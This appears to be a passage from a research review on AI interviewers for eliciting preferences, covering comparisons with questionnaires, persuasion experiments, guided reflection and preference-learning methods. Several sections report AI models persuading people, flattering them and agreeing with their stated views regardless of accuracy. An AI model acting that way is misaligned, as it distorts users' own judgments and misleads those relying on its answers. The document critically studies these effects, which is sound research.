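Two coders rated a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 for *specificity*, meaning concrete detail about particular experiences, and for *relevance* to the question. Specificity averaged 3.6 with the model and 3.8 with the humans, but the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points. Relevance averaged 4.9 in both groups. The one clear sign of trouble was that five of the 20 students with the AI interviewer used a button to skip questions, 22 times in all, while none of the students with a human interviewer did.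 Students may feel less rude refusing a machine, or the later probes may have become repetitive.

These results support using a model in place of a lightly trained assistant who types questions. They give much less support for replacing an expert who can interview people in person, and Guven and colleagues say their results don't show that a model can do this.

### Comparisons with questionnaires

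Without an AI interviewer, most researchers who want to ask thousands of people what they think would use a questionnaire, possibly with a few free-text boxes. Geiecke and Jaravel compared their AI interviewer with such boxes by randomly assigning 466 American respondents to one or the other in a study of what gives people's lives meaning. People who were interviewed wrote 142% more words and were more confident about their answers than those who used the text boxes. Trained sociologists thought the interviews also gave a deeper understanding of people's views.

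Some of the extra words may come simply from asking people again. Geiecke and Jaravel describe a 2025 study in which Cuevas and colleagues compared a language model with a simple interviewer that asked the same follow-up questions whatever the person had said. People were more satisfied with the language model, but their answers were no richer by the measures used. A text box without follow-up questions is therefore a weak baseline for judging an AI interviewer.

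The extra confidence could come from drawing out views that respondents already held or from shaping their views. Geiecke and Jaravel suggest that follow-up questions can help respondents "refine and clarify their own thoughts", which would probably involve some of both.

The largest comparison with a conventional survey comes from Germany. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, recruited people from two online panels in autumn 2025 and had an AI interview them about migration policy for about ten minutes. They then gave the same people a standard questionnaire with all the migration questions from the German Longitudinal Election Study, an academic election survey. The researchers randomly assigned 1,039 people to speak (317), type (376) or choose between the two (346) in the interview. Among those who could choose, 72% typed.

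The main analysis included only 571 people. Of the 414 people who were assigned to voice or chose it, 217 remained, as did 354 of the 625 in chat. The researchers could not match about a quarter of the interviews and questionnaires, because participants had to enter an identification code by hand. They also excluded people who quit early or took fewer than five turns, and dropout was concentrated among people who had to speak.

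Among people the researchers left out, 31% reported major problems starting the interview, compared with 1% of those they kept, so the favourable ratings come mainly from people for whom the system worked. They rated the interviewer above the middle of the scale for politeness, clarity and impartiality, and somewhat lower for compassion. They found the interview more motivating than the questionnaire, and a large majority said it let them express their own views better.

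Yet when the researchers asked which format they would prefer next time, many people chose the questionnaire, especially those who had typed. Most of those who had chosen to speak preferred the interview, but people who choose to speak are presumably comfortable talking to a computer. People can evidently believe an interview represents them better and still not want to do another one. This matters for research on considered preferences because people who return for a second interview may differ from those who don't.

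The transcripts contain information that the questionnaire misses. Supporters of the centre-left SPD and the pro-business FDP had fairly similar average scores, 5.2 and 6.6, on an 11-point scale from making immigration easier to restricting it. In the interviews, however, social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters talked about and 9% of what FDP supporters talked about. Two people with the same score may want different policies, and a model given only their scores could not distinguish between them.

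The interview guide prompted some of the topics that Wuttke and colleagues describe as coming to mind spontaneously, though others probably did arise that way. Everyone was asked how the political parties had handled migration and which measures they would adopt, so it is not surprising that people talked a lot about government failure. They were also asked to describe "a typical person" who had come to Germany in the last ten years, which might lead someone who had been thinking about housing shortages to think about a particular kind of migrant instead.

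Most of the reasons people gave were not the kind that would show careful reflection. In every party's group, judgments and claims made up 51% to 58% of the arguments, personal anecdotes about a tenth, and statistics less than 2%. People don't need statistics to have a considered view, and the interviewer didn't ask for any, but a longer answer may still be a series of opinions.

Everyone took the questionnaire after the interview, so the researchers can't tell whether talking to the AI changed participants' answers. Wuttke and colleagues recommend randomising the order in future, which would provide a comparison group who answered the questionnaire before being interviewed.

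### Speaking, typing and fatigue

In the German study, people who spoke produced an average of 609 words, about twice the 300 words of those who typed. A few very long typed interviews raise the average for typing. The medians, 556 and 222, suggest that a typical speaker said two and a half times as much as a typical typist wrote. The two groups also used different models, GPT-4o in the chat and OpenAI's GPT Realtime in the voice interviews, and speakers could interrupt the interviewer. The difference in length reflects the models and the ability to interrupt, as well as the effort of typing.

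The typed answers also shrank as the interview went on. In Wuttke and colleagues' turn-by-turn figures, they peaked at about 53 words on the fifth turn, fell to 16 by the tenth, and then stayed at 10 to 15. The main text dates the decline from about the tenth turn, later than these figures show. Spoken answers remained at 40 to 44 words until the thirteenth turn and then fell to about 26 by the twentieth. Later questions may need shorter answers, but both groups had the same guide, so this can't easily explain why the typed answers shrank so much sooner.

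This is a problem for interviews that rely on a long series of probes to get people to reflect. People who type their answers put the most effort into the first ones and the least into the later ones, when the interviewer is supposed to get past their first reply. The accountant got from her e-mail to her children within three answers, so fatigue would hardly have affected her. But if the interviewer had then asked what she would give up for those evenings, or what her clients would think, she might have typed "not sure" because she wanted to finish.

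This makes the average of 31 questions per AI interview in Guven and colleagues' study less impressive. Their students also typed their answers, and fatigue might explain both the shorter answers and the skipped questions, though Guven and colleagues didn't report how answer length changed during the interview. Fewer, better-chosen probes might lead people to think more, even if they wrote less.

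Speaking is less tiring than typing, but it doesn't necessarily produce more careful answers. In the seminar study, Wuttke and colleagues noticed that people tended to think before typing, while speaking encouraged them to think aloud. One observer wrote that a student who was typing concentrated so hard on writing good sentences that she couldn't elaborate freely. The later German study seems to give only weak evidence that writing is more elaborate. Typed sentences averaged 29 words and spoken ones 18, but a few people with very long sentences account for most of that gap, and the medians were 19 and 17.

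Letting people speak first and then read and correct a short written version might work better for a considered preference. Respondents in the seminar study could do something similar by editing the transcript of each spoken answer before sending it, but only one of the five students in the AI interviews found the recording reliable enough to use for most of the interview.

### What the quality measures leave out

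These researchers took most of their measures from qualitative sociology, where an interviewer tries to understand how a person sees the world. The measures are reasonable for that purpose, but they do not measure whether the person has thought about a preference or would stand by it.

Length is the easiest thing to count. Sociologists value time spent with a person because an interviewer learns little from someone who barely speaks. But people can talk at length about something they have never considered, and Guven and colleagues acknowledge that a long answer may just be wordy. A considered answer can also be very short, as when someone who has thought for years about whether to have children answers in one word.

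Specificity is better evidence that a preference is considered. The economist Truman Bewley, whom Geiecke and Jaravel quote, warned that abstract questions lead people away from what they know by experience to speculations that "may reflect only passing thoughts". A detailed account of a recent day at work is less likely to be a passing thought. However, details about the past don't establish what someone wants in future, and people have no experience of a technology that doesn't exist yet. Participants in the study by Hall and colleagues could argue for opinions they had never expressed, so a specific reason someone gives may not be the reason for their preference.

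A high relevance score shows only that the person answered the question. If the question was leading, an answer that goes along with it will score 5 out of 5, while one that objects to the question might score lower.

Satisfaction depends on the interviewer's manner, and people may like an interviewer that praises them. Geiecke and Jaravel's interviewer ends by asking how well the interview summarises the person's views, from 1 (poorly) to 4 (very well). This question comes closer to measuring reflective endorsement, but the person answers it in the same chat, before she has had time to reconsider.

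An interview that led the accountant to talk about dinner with her children could score the same on all four measures as one that led her to talk about more interesting clients. In either interview, she could write 300 words, describe a particular evening or client, keep to the subject and say that the conversation captured her views very well.

### The same prompt on another model

An AI interviewer's behaviour depends on the model as well as the instructions. Wuttke and colleagues wrote and tested their prompt with GPT-4o. When OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before their fieldwork, they tried the same prompt with the newer model in a pre-test, and the interviews got markedly worse. GPT-5 failed to keep the conversation on the subject and asked so many probes that the interviews became far too long, so the researchers went back to GPT-4o.

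They report no figures for this pre-test, and a prompt written for GPT-5 might have worked well, so the result isn't good evidence that newer models are worse interviewers. It does show that the prompt alone doesn't determine how an interview goes, and that a generally capable model won't necessarily interview well with a given prompt. In the seminar study, GPT-4 Turbo asked suitable follow-up questions in internal tests but often failed to in the real interviews. Wuttke and colleagues attribute this to unintended effects of minor changes in the prompt's wording.

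The pre-test compared how the models interviewed, not the preferences people reported. Still, a model that asks twice as many probes has twice as many chances to introduce a slant, and tired respondents may agree just to finish. If a company changes the model during a study or between yearly studies, an apparent change in what people want may come from the new model. Researchers could check this by randomly assigning people to the old or new model for a while.

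None of the comparisons above shows how AI interviewers perform in general, because each tested particular models, all from 2025 or earlier, with particular prompts. A newer model might ask better follow-up questions, but it might also be better at persuading people to adopt a view.

### Positionality and reflexivity

Cotter, De and Kumar object that an AI interviewer has no standpoint and cannot examine its own influence. Their objection relies on two ideas from qualitative research. *Positionality* is the effect that an interviewer's background and place in society have on what she asks and hears, and on what people are willing to tell her. *Reflexivity* is her practice of examining and reporting that effect.

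A woman who interviews people about migration may herself be the daughter of refugees. Some people may tell her more because of this, and others less. She can disclose her background to her readers, and she can check her transcripts to see whether she pressed harder on people who wanted tighter borders. The sociologists Mario Small and Jessica Calarco write that a qualitative researcher "not only collects the data but also produces the data", so an account of the researcher helps readers judge the data.

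A language model has no personal history to disclose, such as its parents or neighbourhood, but its training may still have given it habits, such as treating family time as a deeper wish than good work. It can't reliably report these habits. If someone asks why it chose a probe, it can write a plausible explanation, but the explanation may not describe what actually produced the probe.

Human interviewers don't fully know how they influence answers either. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people may not know what produced their judgments, and this applies to interviewers too. In the seminar study, the student interviewers suggested answers more often than the model did, even though they had just learned not to. Readers could not have found out which answers a student had suggested from an honest statement of her background. Someone had to check the transcripts, and researchers can do that for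 a model too.

Defenders of AI interviewers can also argue that they are more uniform. A large study needs many human interviewers, each with different habits, whereas one model with one prompt can interview everybody. Uniformity helps when researchers compare groups. If the model shifts the answers of SPD and FDP supporters equally far towards restriction, the difference between the groups stays correct even though both averages are wrong. But the model's probes depend on what people say, so it may well shift the two groups by different amounts.

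Using the same model for every interview can make the overall result less accurate. Suppose that human interviewers shift their respondents' support for a policy, some up and some down, with a standard deviation of five percentage points around zero. If twenty of them do the same number of interviews each, their average shift will typically be about 5/√20, or 1.1 points. A single model that shifts support by five points shifts the overall result by five, however many people it interviews. A slant shared by human interviewers also affects the overall result, but if the interviewers differ, researchers can detect this by comparing their results.

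The interviews were also less uniform than the argument requires. The number of probes varied from interview to interview in the study by Guven and colleagues, and their model malfunctioned on the first day. The German researchers used different models for speech and text. A model's real advantage is that researchers can keep a copy, change one instruction and randomly assign people to the two versions. They could then examine the interviewer's influence without relying on the model's own account of it.

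Wuttke and colleagues came close to doing this. They randomly varied the prompt, and the longer version contained detailed rules on neutrality, including a ban on remarks such as "That is an important thought". The change had no statistically significant effect on the outcomes they report. They considered coding what the interviewer said but didn't, so it is unclear whether the rules reduced praise or leading questions at all. Coding these remarks could have answered much of the objection.

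The other argument is that people may tell a machine things they would hide from a person who might disapprove. Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election, and some who preferred an AI interviewer said this was because it did not judge them. Their reasons show how they felt about the interviewer, but don't establish that they told it more than they would have told a human. Wuttke and colleagues asked people how honestly they had answered, and had planned to compare speech with chat, but left that analysis to others.

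The skipped questions in the study by Guven and colleagues could count for or against candour. A student who skips a question instead of inventing an answer is being honest in a way, but the interviewer learns nothing about what she thinks. An anonymous questionnaire also spares people from being judged, so candour is mainly a reason to prefer an AI to a human interviewer. Candour also helps only with views that people already have. Someone with no settled opinion about how much an AI should decide for her can be completely honest and still take her answer from the interviewer's last follow-up question.

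## Experiments on whether talking to an AI changes what people think

Randomised experiments can show whether talking to an AI changes people's opinions, by comparing people who talked to one with people who did something else. The main experiments study political opinions rather than what people want for themselves, and they differ most in how hard the AI tries to persuade.

### Deliberate persuasion

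Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in the UK (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). On a scale from 0 to 100, the conversations moved people's attitudes an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of training and instructions. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate, so a large shift is not evidence that people became better informed.

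*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), a follow-up by Hackenburg and other colleagues, found that models persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did. The models were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A person who donated would seem to pass the test of later choices, even though the AI had set out to persuade her.

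Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that conversations with a model lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In 2026 they found that models can also convince people to believe them. A model's instructions can therefore determine whether a conversation weakens or strengthens a belief.

These experiments show what a conversation can do to people's opinions, but an interviewer that follows its rules doesn't argue for anything. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with spoken conversations that comes somewhat closer to an interview. The researchers asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far), and then randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups talked to GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers instructed the model to maintain that feminism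 had not gone far enough in one group and that it had gone too far in another, in both cases only as long as it found the position tenable. In the third group, they assigned it no position. They never instructed it to persuade anyone. The fourth group recorded a short statement of their views and didn't talk to an AI.

Saying an opinion aloud could change it, so a control group that records a statement is better than one that does nothing. Compared with people who recorded a statement, those whose AI took the view that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points towards that view. Those whose AI took the opposite view moved only 0.38 points towards thinking that feminism had gone too far.

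The AI also argued less well for "too far" than for "not far enough". Frantzi and colleagues had a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, code the conversations, and its codes matched a human coder's about 92% of the time. When people disagreed with the AI's assigned position, it responded to their actual reasons in 83% of conversations when arguing "not far enough", but in only 25% when arguing "too far". In the other cases it tended to hedge or change the subject. Its training may have made one position easier for it to defend, or there may be fewer good arguments for the other. People rated the AI about equally persuasive whichever position it argued, so their impressions would not have revealed the difference.

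### Open discussion

In the group where the AI had no assigned position, people still moved slightly towards "not far enough", by 0.37 points on an 11-point scale (standard error 0.14). Those who initially disagreed with that view moved more.

Frantzi and colleagues attribute the shift to a bias in the model, which is consistent with its much better arguments for that side. But ten minutes of talking about feminism might lead some people to the same view without any persuasion, and others may have given the answer they thought more respectable. The study also had no later survey to show whether the change lasted.

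The two groups whose AI had an assigned position resemble the mirror-image interviewers suggested earlier for separating reflection from slant, but the model clearly did not argue equally well for both sides. If it had pushed equally hard in both directions, the pushes would cancel out in the average of the two shifts, (−0.96 + 0.38)/2 = −0.29, and reflection would explain most of the −0.37 shift in the group whose AI had no assigned position. As it is, the model's lean could account for both the −0.29 average and the −0.37 shift.

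People in this experiment had a discussion with the AI rather than an interview. Even when the AI had no assigned position, it brought up new facts or examples in 73% of its conversations. An AI interviewer that only asks questions would have fewer ways to influence people, and might have changed their views less.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the largest experiment on open discussion. In it, 4,088 people in the US rated policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after a typed conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of them discussed the proposals, and the rest discussed travel. The models had no instructions about how to discuss the proposals, except not to reveal their names. People could edit the ready-made opening message, which asked the AI to be a discussion partner.

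Ratings of political proposals changed by 0.94 points on average, and ratings of proposals about chatbots by 1.30. These figures count changes in either direction and include people who would have given a slightly different rating the second time anyway, so they are not comparable with the 0.37 points in the voice experiment, which is a net change in one direction relative to a control group. About 44% of the people who discussed the proposals thought the conversation had changed their views.

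Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences between the six models' effects on opinion, although people found some models much more enjoyable and convincing than others. But only about 43 people discussed each of the 12 topics with each model, so the experiment could have detected only fairly large differences. If the models do change people's opinions in similar ways, researchers can't rule out a slant by repeating an interview study with another company's model.

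### Comparing AI chats with deliberative polls

Hewitt and colleagues wanted to know both how large the changes were and whether they were acceptable. They compared them with the results of four deliberative polls that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran between 2019 and 2023, in which people rated the same 65 proposals before and after deliberating. The benchmark tests whether the proposals with larger average gains in support in the polls also had larger average gains after the AI conversations.

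There was a match for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01). The p-value is the probability of a match at least this close if there were no real relationship. There was no sign of a match among people who had talked about travel, so neither answering the survey twice nor using a chatbot explains the matches.

The table uses invented numbers to show what such a match can hide. It gives the change in average support for three proposals in a poll and after conversations with two AIs.

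| Proposal | Deliberative poll | First AI | Second AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth tax | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Ranked-choice voting | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Voter identification | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.2 |

Both AIs have a correlation of 1 with the poll. The first moves people half as far as the poll on every proposal. The second does the same but also adds half a point of support to every proposal, perhaps because it tends to speak well of whatever people ask about. It therefore moves people towards requiring voter identification, while the poll moved them away from it. A correlation measures only whether the proposals come in a similar order with similar relative gaps between them, so researchers also need to check the direction of the change on each one.

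The case for using polls as a standard is that people who disagree about the answer can still agree on a fair procedure. Supporters and opponents of a wealth tax may both accept that people should hear from experts on each side and talk with those who disagree. Hewitt and colleagues argue that opinions formed this way reflect some learning and that people change them mainly for reasons they endorse. If an AI moves people in the same direction, that counts in its favour, although Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may do so in a very different way.

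A persuasive model could match a poll on a proposal without teaching people anything true, for instance by telling them false stories about solar power that happened to increase support for it, as the poll had done. The polls and the models could also share a slant, for example if the people who write briefing materials and the people whose texts train the models have similar views. A close match would then partly measure that slant. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose what goes into the briefings, and that no such choice is entirely neutral.

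A mismatch may also be harmless. An AI might give people a relevant fact that the poll's briefing left out, or the facts may have changed since the poll. Of the 65 proposals, 36 come from a 2023 poll about chatbots, when most people had little experience with them. For reasons like these, Hewitt and colleagues advise investigating each large difference individually and do not recommend training models to match the polls.

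In the polls, people's ratings became less spread out, and the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points. After the AI conversations, the ratings were slightly more spread out, and the gap between the parties hardly changed. The increase in spread was not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the AIs agreed with people more than political opponents would have, but they did not test this.

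If an interview study's average results matched those of a deliberative poll, that would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show whether a particular participant changed her mind for a good reason. The comparison also requires a deliberative poll on the same question, and there is no obvious one on whether people would rather have more time with their families or more interesting work.

### Guided reflection

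A *reflector* is an AI that helps people examine their own views without trying to change them. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested a reflector before group discussions among 1,173 people in the US. Each person read a neutral briefing on one of three policies and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, and an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

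The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three seven-minute activities. Some talked to the reflector, which ran on Google's Gemma 4 model. Others reflected alone in writing, guided by questions about their main reason, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might argue. The control group watched an unrelated video. Afterward, everyone rated the policy again, discussed it for ten minutes with two other people from the same condition, and rated it once more.

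| | AI reflector | Written reflection | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average size of change before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average size of change over the whole session | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

When people in the video group answered the same question twice within minutes, about one in six changed their rating, which gives a baseline for how much ratings vary. Written reflection raised that share by 5.6 percentage points, and talking to the reflector raised it by another 7.1. So something in the conversation, beyond the time spent thinking, led more people to change their ratings.

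Written reflection also made opinions slightly more extreme than the video did (d = 0.14, where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers). On a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (strongest possible view), the difference was 0.13 points. Li and colleagues think that people who reason alone tend to collect arguments for what they already believe. The evidence for the difference is weak, because the p-value was 0.041 and the researchers made 18 such comparisons at that stage without correcting for their number. The difference also disappeared after the group discussion. The reflector's group fell between the other two and was not reliably different from either, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI prevented people from becoming more extreme.

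People who had talked to the reflector felt more empathy for people with the opposite view than those who had written alone (d = 0.15), and believed they understood their opponents' reasons better (d = 0.17). Both effects are small and come from people's own ratings. The reflector also improved the discussions that followed, by d = 0.31 compared with the video and d = 0.27 compared with writing, mostly in groups whose members disagreed. However, the same Gemma model that had talked to these participants also scored the discussions, and it may have given higher scores to a style of argument they had picked up from it. Scores from a Gemini model and from human raters agreed fairly well with Gemma's, which makes this bias less likely.

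Written reflection may have been better at helping people recognise what they didn't know, which is part of forming a considered preference. It led 42% of people to admit that they lacked knowledge about the policy, compared with 22% of those who talked to the reflector. Admitting this did not improve the discussions, but people who realise they don't know how a policy works can better decide whether they need to find out. The reflector partly made up for this by suggesting a search when people asked for facts, and more people in its group said they had looked something up.

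Li and colleagues conclude that the reflector did not systematically steer people, because the total amount of change and its overall direction were similar in all three conditions. But they compared direction over the whole session, after everyone had spent ten minutes in a discussion with two other people. That discussion could have hidden a shift in one direction that was present just before it. An interview study has no such discussion, so it would record people's answers at the earlier point, when the reflector's group had changed more than the others.

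The reflector had stricter instructions than most AI interviewers. It was not to praise anyone's view, suggest that changing one's mind showed better thinking, keep asking for more reasons for the same position, or even conduct an interview. But it was allowed to raise a consideration on the other side, so it could still present an argument, even by asking a question.

In one conversation, a supporter of the Medicaid requirement remarked that health was the greatest source of wealth. The reflector asked how the principle that people should contribute in order to receive help fitted with the fact that people may need to be healthy to work. The question raises a common objection to the policy. The participant had mentioned health, but the reflector connected it to work. The participant's rating did not change after the reflection and fell by one point after the group discussion. Li and colleagues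 reasonably present this as a case where the reflector brought out a tension in the participant's own views, but an opponent of the policy trying to change the participant's mind might have asked the same question.

### Agreement as influence

An AI can also influence people through *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to. This can be hard to detect because its main effect may be to prevent a change. Suppose the accountant says that e-mail is her main problem, and the interviewer calls this a very sensible priority. She may keep her answer and become more confident in it. Comparing her answers before and after would show no change, even if a less agreeable interviewer would have led her to reconsider.

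In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people in the US discuss three proposals (stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. In separate tests where a simulated user kept insisting on another answer, the version told to prioritize accuracy ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

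People changed their rating of a proposal about equally often with all four versions, in 36% to 39% of discussions. But their views became stronger in 19% of discussions with the accurate version, compared with 26% to 28% with the other three. They became less confident in 14% of discussions with the accurate version, compared with 4% with the version without special instructions. The difference in confidence is less certain, because the overall test across the four versions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056) after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes.

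Every participant talked to an AI, so it is unclear how many would have changed their rating without one. The video group's results in the reflection experiment suggest that a good part of the change may come simply from answering twice, though that experiment used different questions and scales.

People were least satisfied with the accurate version and gave it 3.7 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic version. They rated the version without special instructions about as highly as the sycophantic ones. That version was itself fairly sycophantic, agreeing with the user's stated view in 72% to 80% of test questions where a neutral model would average 50%. Researchers who choose an AI interviewer because people enjoy talking to it may therefore choose one that seldom leads them to reconsider their views.

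However, the accurate version may have been colder as well as less agreeable, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the two. An interviewer could probably be warm without endorsing what people say, for example by thanking someone for explaining her day but not calling her priorities sensible.

Other experiments found clearer effects. Naveed and Fain describe one by Rathje and colleagues in which political conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. In another, by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became more confident that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

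By contrast, Frantzi and colleagues found no association between sycophancy and opinion change in conversations about feminism (b = −0.05, standard error 0.25). They counted a conversation as sycophantic if the AI reinforced the person's opinion without really challenging it, either by agreeing or by softening its objections until they had no force. This was true of 98% of the conversations without an assigned position and 87% of the others. The estimate is imprecise because so few conversations were not sycophantic. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.4, so the effect could be as large as the whole shift in the group without an assigned position.

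That average could also miss sycophancy's most likely effect. If sycophancy pushes people on each side further in the direction they already lean, the opposing shifts cancel out. Frantzi and colleagues therefore checked whether the association depended on people's initial opinions, and found no clear sign that it did. The AI was not randomly assigned to be sycophantic, so neither result shows what sycophancy causes.

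The voice experiment shows that an AI can be sycophantic and still have a slant. The model without an assigned position flattered or accommodated almost everyone, yet the group's views shifted overall in one direction. People who had a sycophantic conversation felt the AI was closer to their views. An AI interviewer could therefore steer people while seeming to share their views.

### The missing experiment

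None of these experiments randomly assigned people to either a neutral AI interview about what they want or no interview, and then asked both groups the same question. Two come close. The voice experiment included conversations without an assigned position, but the AI was free to argue in them. The reflection experiment has the advantage of a written reflection group, but its AI could raise opposing considerations. Both experiments were about public policy or social issues, and neither followed up with people after the session.

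An experiment could test the claim that people who first say they want productivity really want time with their families. A week before the interviews, everyone would divide 100 points among several things that AI might give them, such as less routine work, more interesting work, more money and more time with family. People who aren't interviewed would have no interview answers to compare, but they could still divide the points twice, like everyone else. The researchers would then randomly assign people to five groups.

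| Group | What people do for fifteen minutes | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated conversation | Talk to the AI about travel | Shows how much answers vary without any reflection on the question |
| Written reflection | Answer the interview's main questions alone | Shows what thinking alone adds |
| Neutral interview | Answer the same questions and open follow-ups such as "What would that change for you?" | Shows what the AI's replies and follow-ups add to thinking alone |
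| Interview leaning towards family | Answer the same questions, with follow-ups about what they would do with free evenings | Shows how far slanted follow-ups can raise the points for family |
| Interview leaning towards work | Answer the same questions, with follow-ups about what better work they could do | Shows how far slanted follow-ups can raise the points for interesting work |

The leaning interviews give a sense of how much follow-up questions can change answers. If they differ by 20 points for family and the neutral interview differs from written reflection by two, the neutral interview has little effect by comparison. To check that the neutral interviewer is neutral, people who don't know which group a transcript came from could code its follow-up questions for any lean. Half of the neutral interviews could use another company's model.

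Asking people a question beforehand could affect their later answers, because they may want to be consistent or may start thinking about the question early. Frantzi and colleagues placed their question alongside two unrelated ones to reduce this problem. A more thorough solution is to skip the first survey for a random half of each group and check whether the two halves answer differently afterward.

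The main outcome would be how people divide the points immediately afterwards and again a month later. The researchers should report both the average change for each wish and the average size of individual changes, because increases and decreases cancel out in the first. At the end, participants could choose between two free courses, one on finishing work earlier and the other on taking on more demanding projects. Their choice would show whether the new preference affects what they do.

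A month after the interview, each participant would also see both of their earlier answers and the follow-up questions between them, and say which answer they endorse. Before answering, a randomly chosen half of them could read a short argument for each of the main wishes, written by people who disagree about them. These steps would cover the counterargument and reflective endorsement tests.

With about 150 people in each group, the voice experiment could reliably detect shifts of about 0.4 points on its 11-point scale. Detecting a shift half that size would require about 600 people in each group, or 3,000 altogether. Researchers would also need to follow up everyone they assigned, including those who quit halfway. Otherwise, if people who dislike being asked about their families drop out of the interview but not the conversation about travel, the interviewed group will seem to care more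 about family even if the interview changed nobody's mind.

Suppose the neutral interview raises the points for family by ten compared with written reflection. If the increase fades within a month and people say their first answer was right, the interview produced a temporary preference, as giving reasons seems to have done with the students' posters. If the increase lasts, survives the opposing arguments and affects which course people choose, the interview probably helped them form a preference they stand by. The researchers would still have to compare the neutral interviewer's questions with those of the two leaning interviewers to check for steering.

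## Tests of interviews that tell a system what one user wants

Some AI interviews customize a product, such as a social media feed or an e-mail filter, for the person being interviewed. Their conclusions are easier to check than a report on what 80,000 people want, because they lead to predictions about one person, who can show whether the predictions are right. If an interviewer concludes that someone doesn't want posts about football, that person can look at ten posts and say whether the conclusion is correct.

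This is a version of the test of later choices, but in most of the studies the later choice comes within an hour, and in some the interview may have changed it.

### Questions instead of labels

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced the general method, called *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. A language model asks a user free-form questions about what they want. A model then reads the conversation and predicts the user's decisions on new cases. The researchers compare the predictions with the user's real decisions, called *held-out answers* because the model doesn't see them beforehand.

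The main alternatives to GATE were instructions that users write and examples that they label. People who write instructions leave out whatever they haven't thought of. Labels show what someone decided but not why, so a model usually needs many of them, though fewer if an algorithm picks the most informative examples (*active learning*). The paper concludes that GATE was "(sometimes)" more accurate than these alternatives and took users less effort.

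Suppose the accountant wants an assistant to decide which e-mails should reach her after six. The interviewer asks what would justify interrupting dinner, and she mentions tax deadlines. It asks whether an angry client would, and she says no. The assistant writes the rule "after six, show only messages about a deadline in the next two days", and she approves it. The assistant then applies the rule to 20 old messages and predicts that she would want to see 4 that evening. She sorts the same messages without seeing the predictions. She also picks 4, including 3 that the assistant picked, so they agree on 18 of the 20.

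That is 90%, but an assistant that held back everything would have agreed with her on 16 messages, or 80%. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the success rates for the two kinds of message. The assistant was right about 3 of the 4 she wanted to see and 15 of the 16 she didn't, which averages 84%. Holding back everything would score 50%. The assistant should also do better than a rule she writes without an interview, since otherwise the interview wasn't worth her time.

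### Reflective dialogue as a reward model

Blair and colleagues used their dialogue to build *reward models*, which score an AI's behaviour so that developers can train the AI to score well. Developers usually train a single reward model on many people's judgments, which can leave minority views with little influence. Blair and colleagues instead made one for each user by having a language model judge behaviour according to that user's own account.

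In their first study, 21 people taught the system what they meant by respectful behaviour. They watched a simple computer game in which four characters each own an orchard and a blue one goes around picking apples and collecting garbage. The method has five steps:

1. The system sorts recorded games into groups of similar ones and shows the user a typical game from each group.
2. The user says whether the blue character behaved respectfully in each game, and why.
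3. A language model guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others to consider. The user responds, and goes through the games again if their definition has changed.
4. For each game in a second set, the model estimates the probability *p* that the user would call it respectful and the probability *q* that they would call it disrespectful. Its uncertainty is 1 − |*p* − *q*|, which is 0 when it is sure and 1 when it is evenly divided. The user judges and explains the most uncertain game, and this repeats until the uncertainty is low enough.
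5. The model reads the whole conversation and gives each new game the verdict it finds more probable.

To save time, the researchers allowed only one round of each loop. The dialogue took about 16 minutes, and participants then labelled 50 games. On 20 games kept for testing, the system's balanced accuracy was 68%. A comparison system that chose games the same way and used participants' explanations without discussing them reached 59%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 5 to 13 points. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when someone will be harmed either way. Accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it, but with so few people the interval for the difference is wide, from 4 to 27 points.

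The dialogue didn't always beat plain labels. A small neural network trained on 30 labels from each person scored 59% on respect, which was worse than the dialogue with only four examples. On the driving dilemmas, the network scored 79%, compared with 65% for the dialogue with six examples. The language model was GPT-3.5, and a current one might do better.

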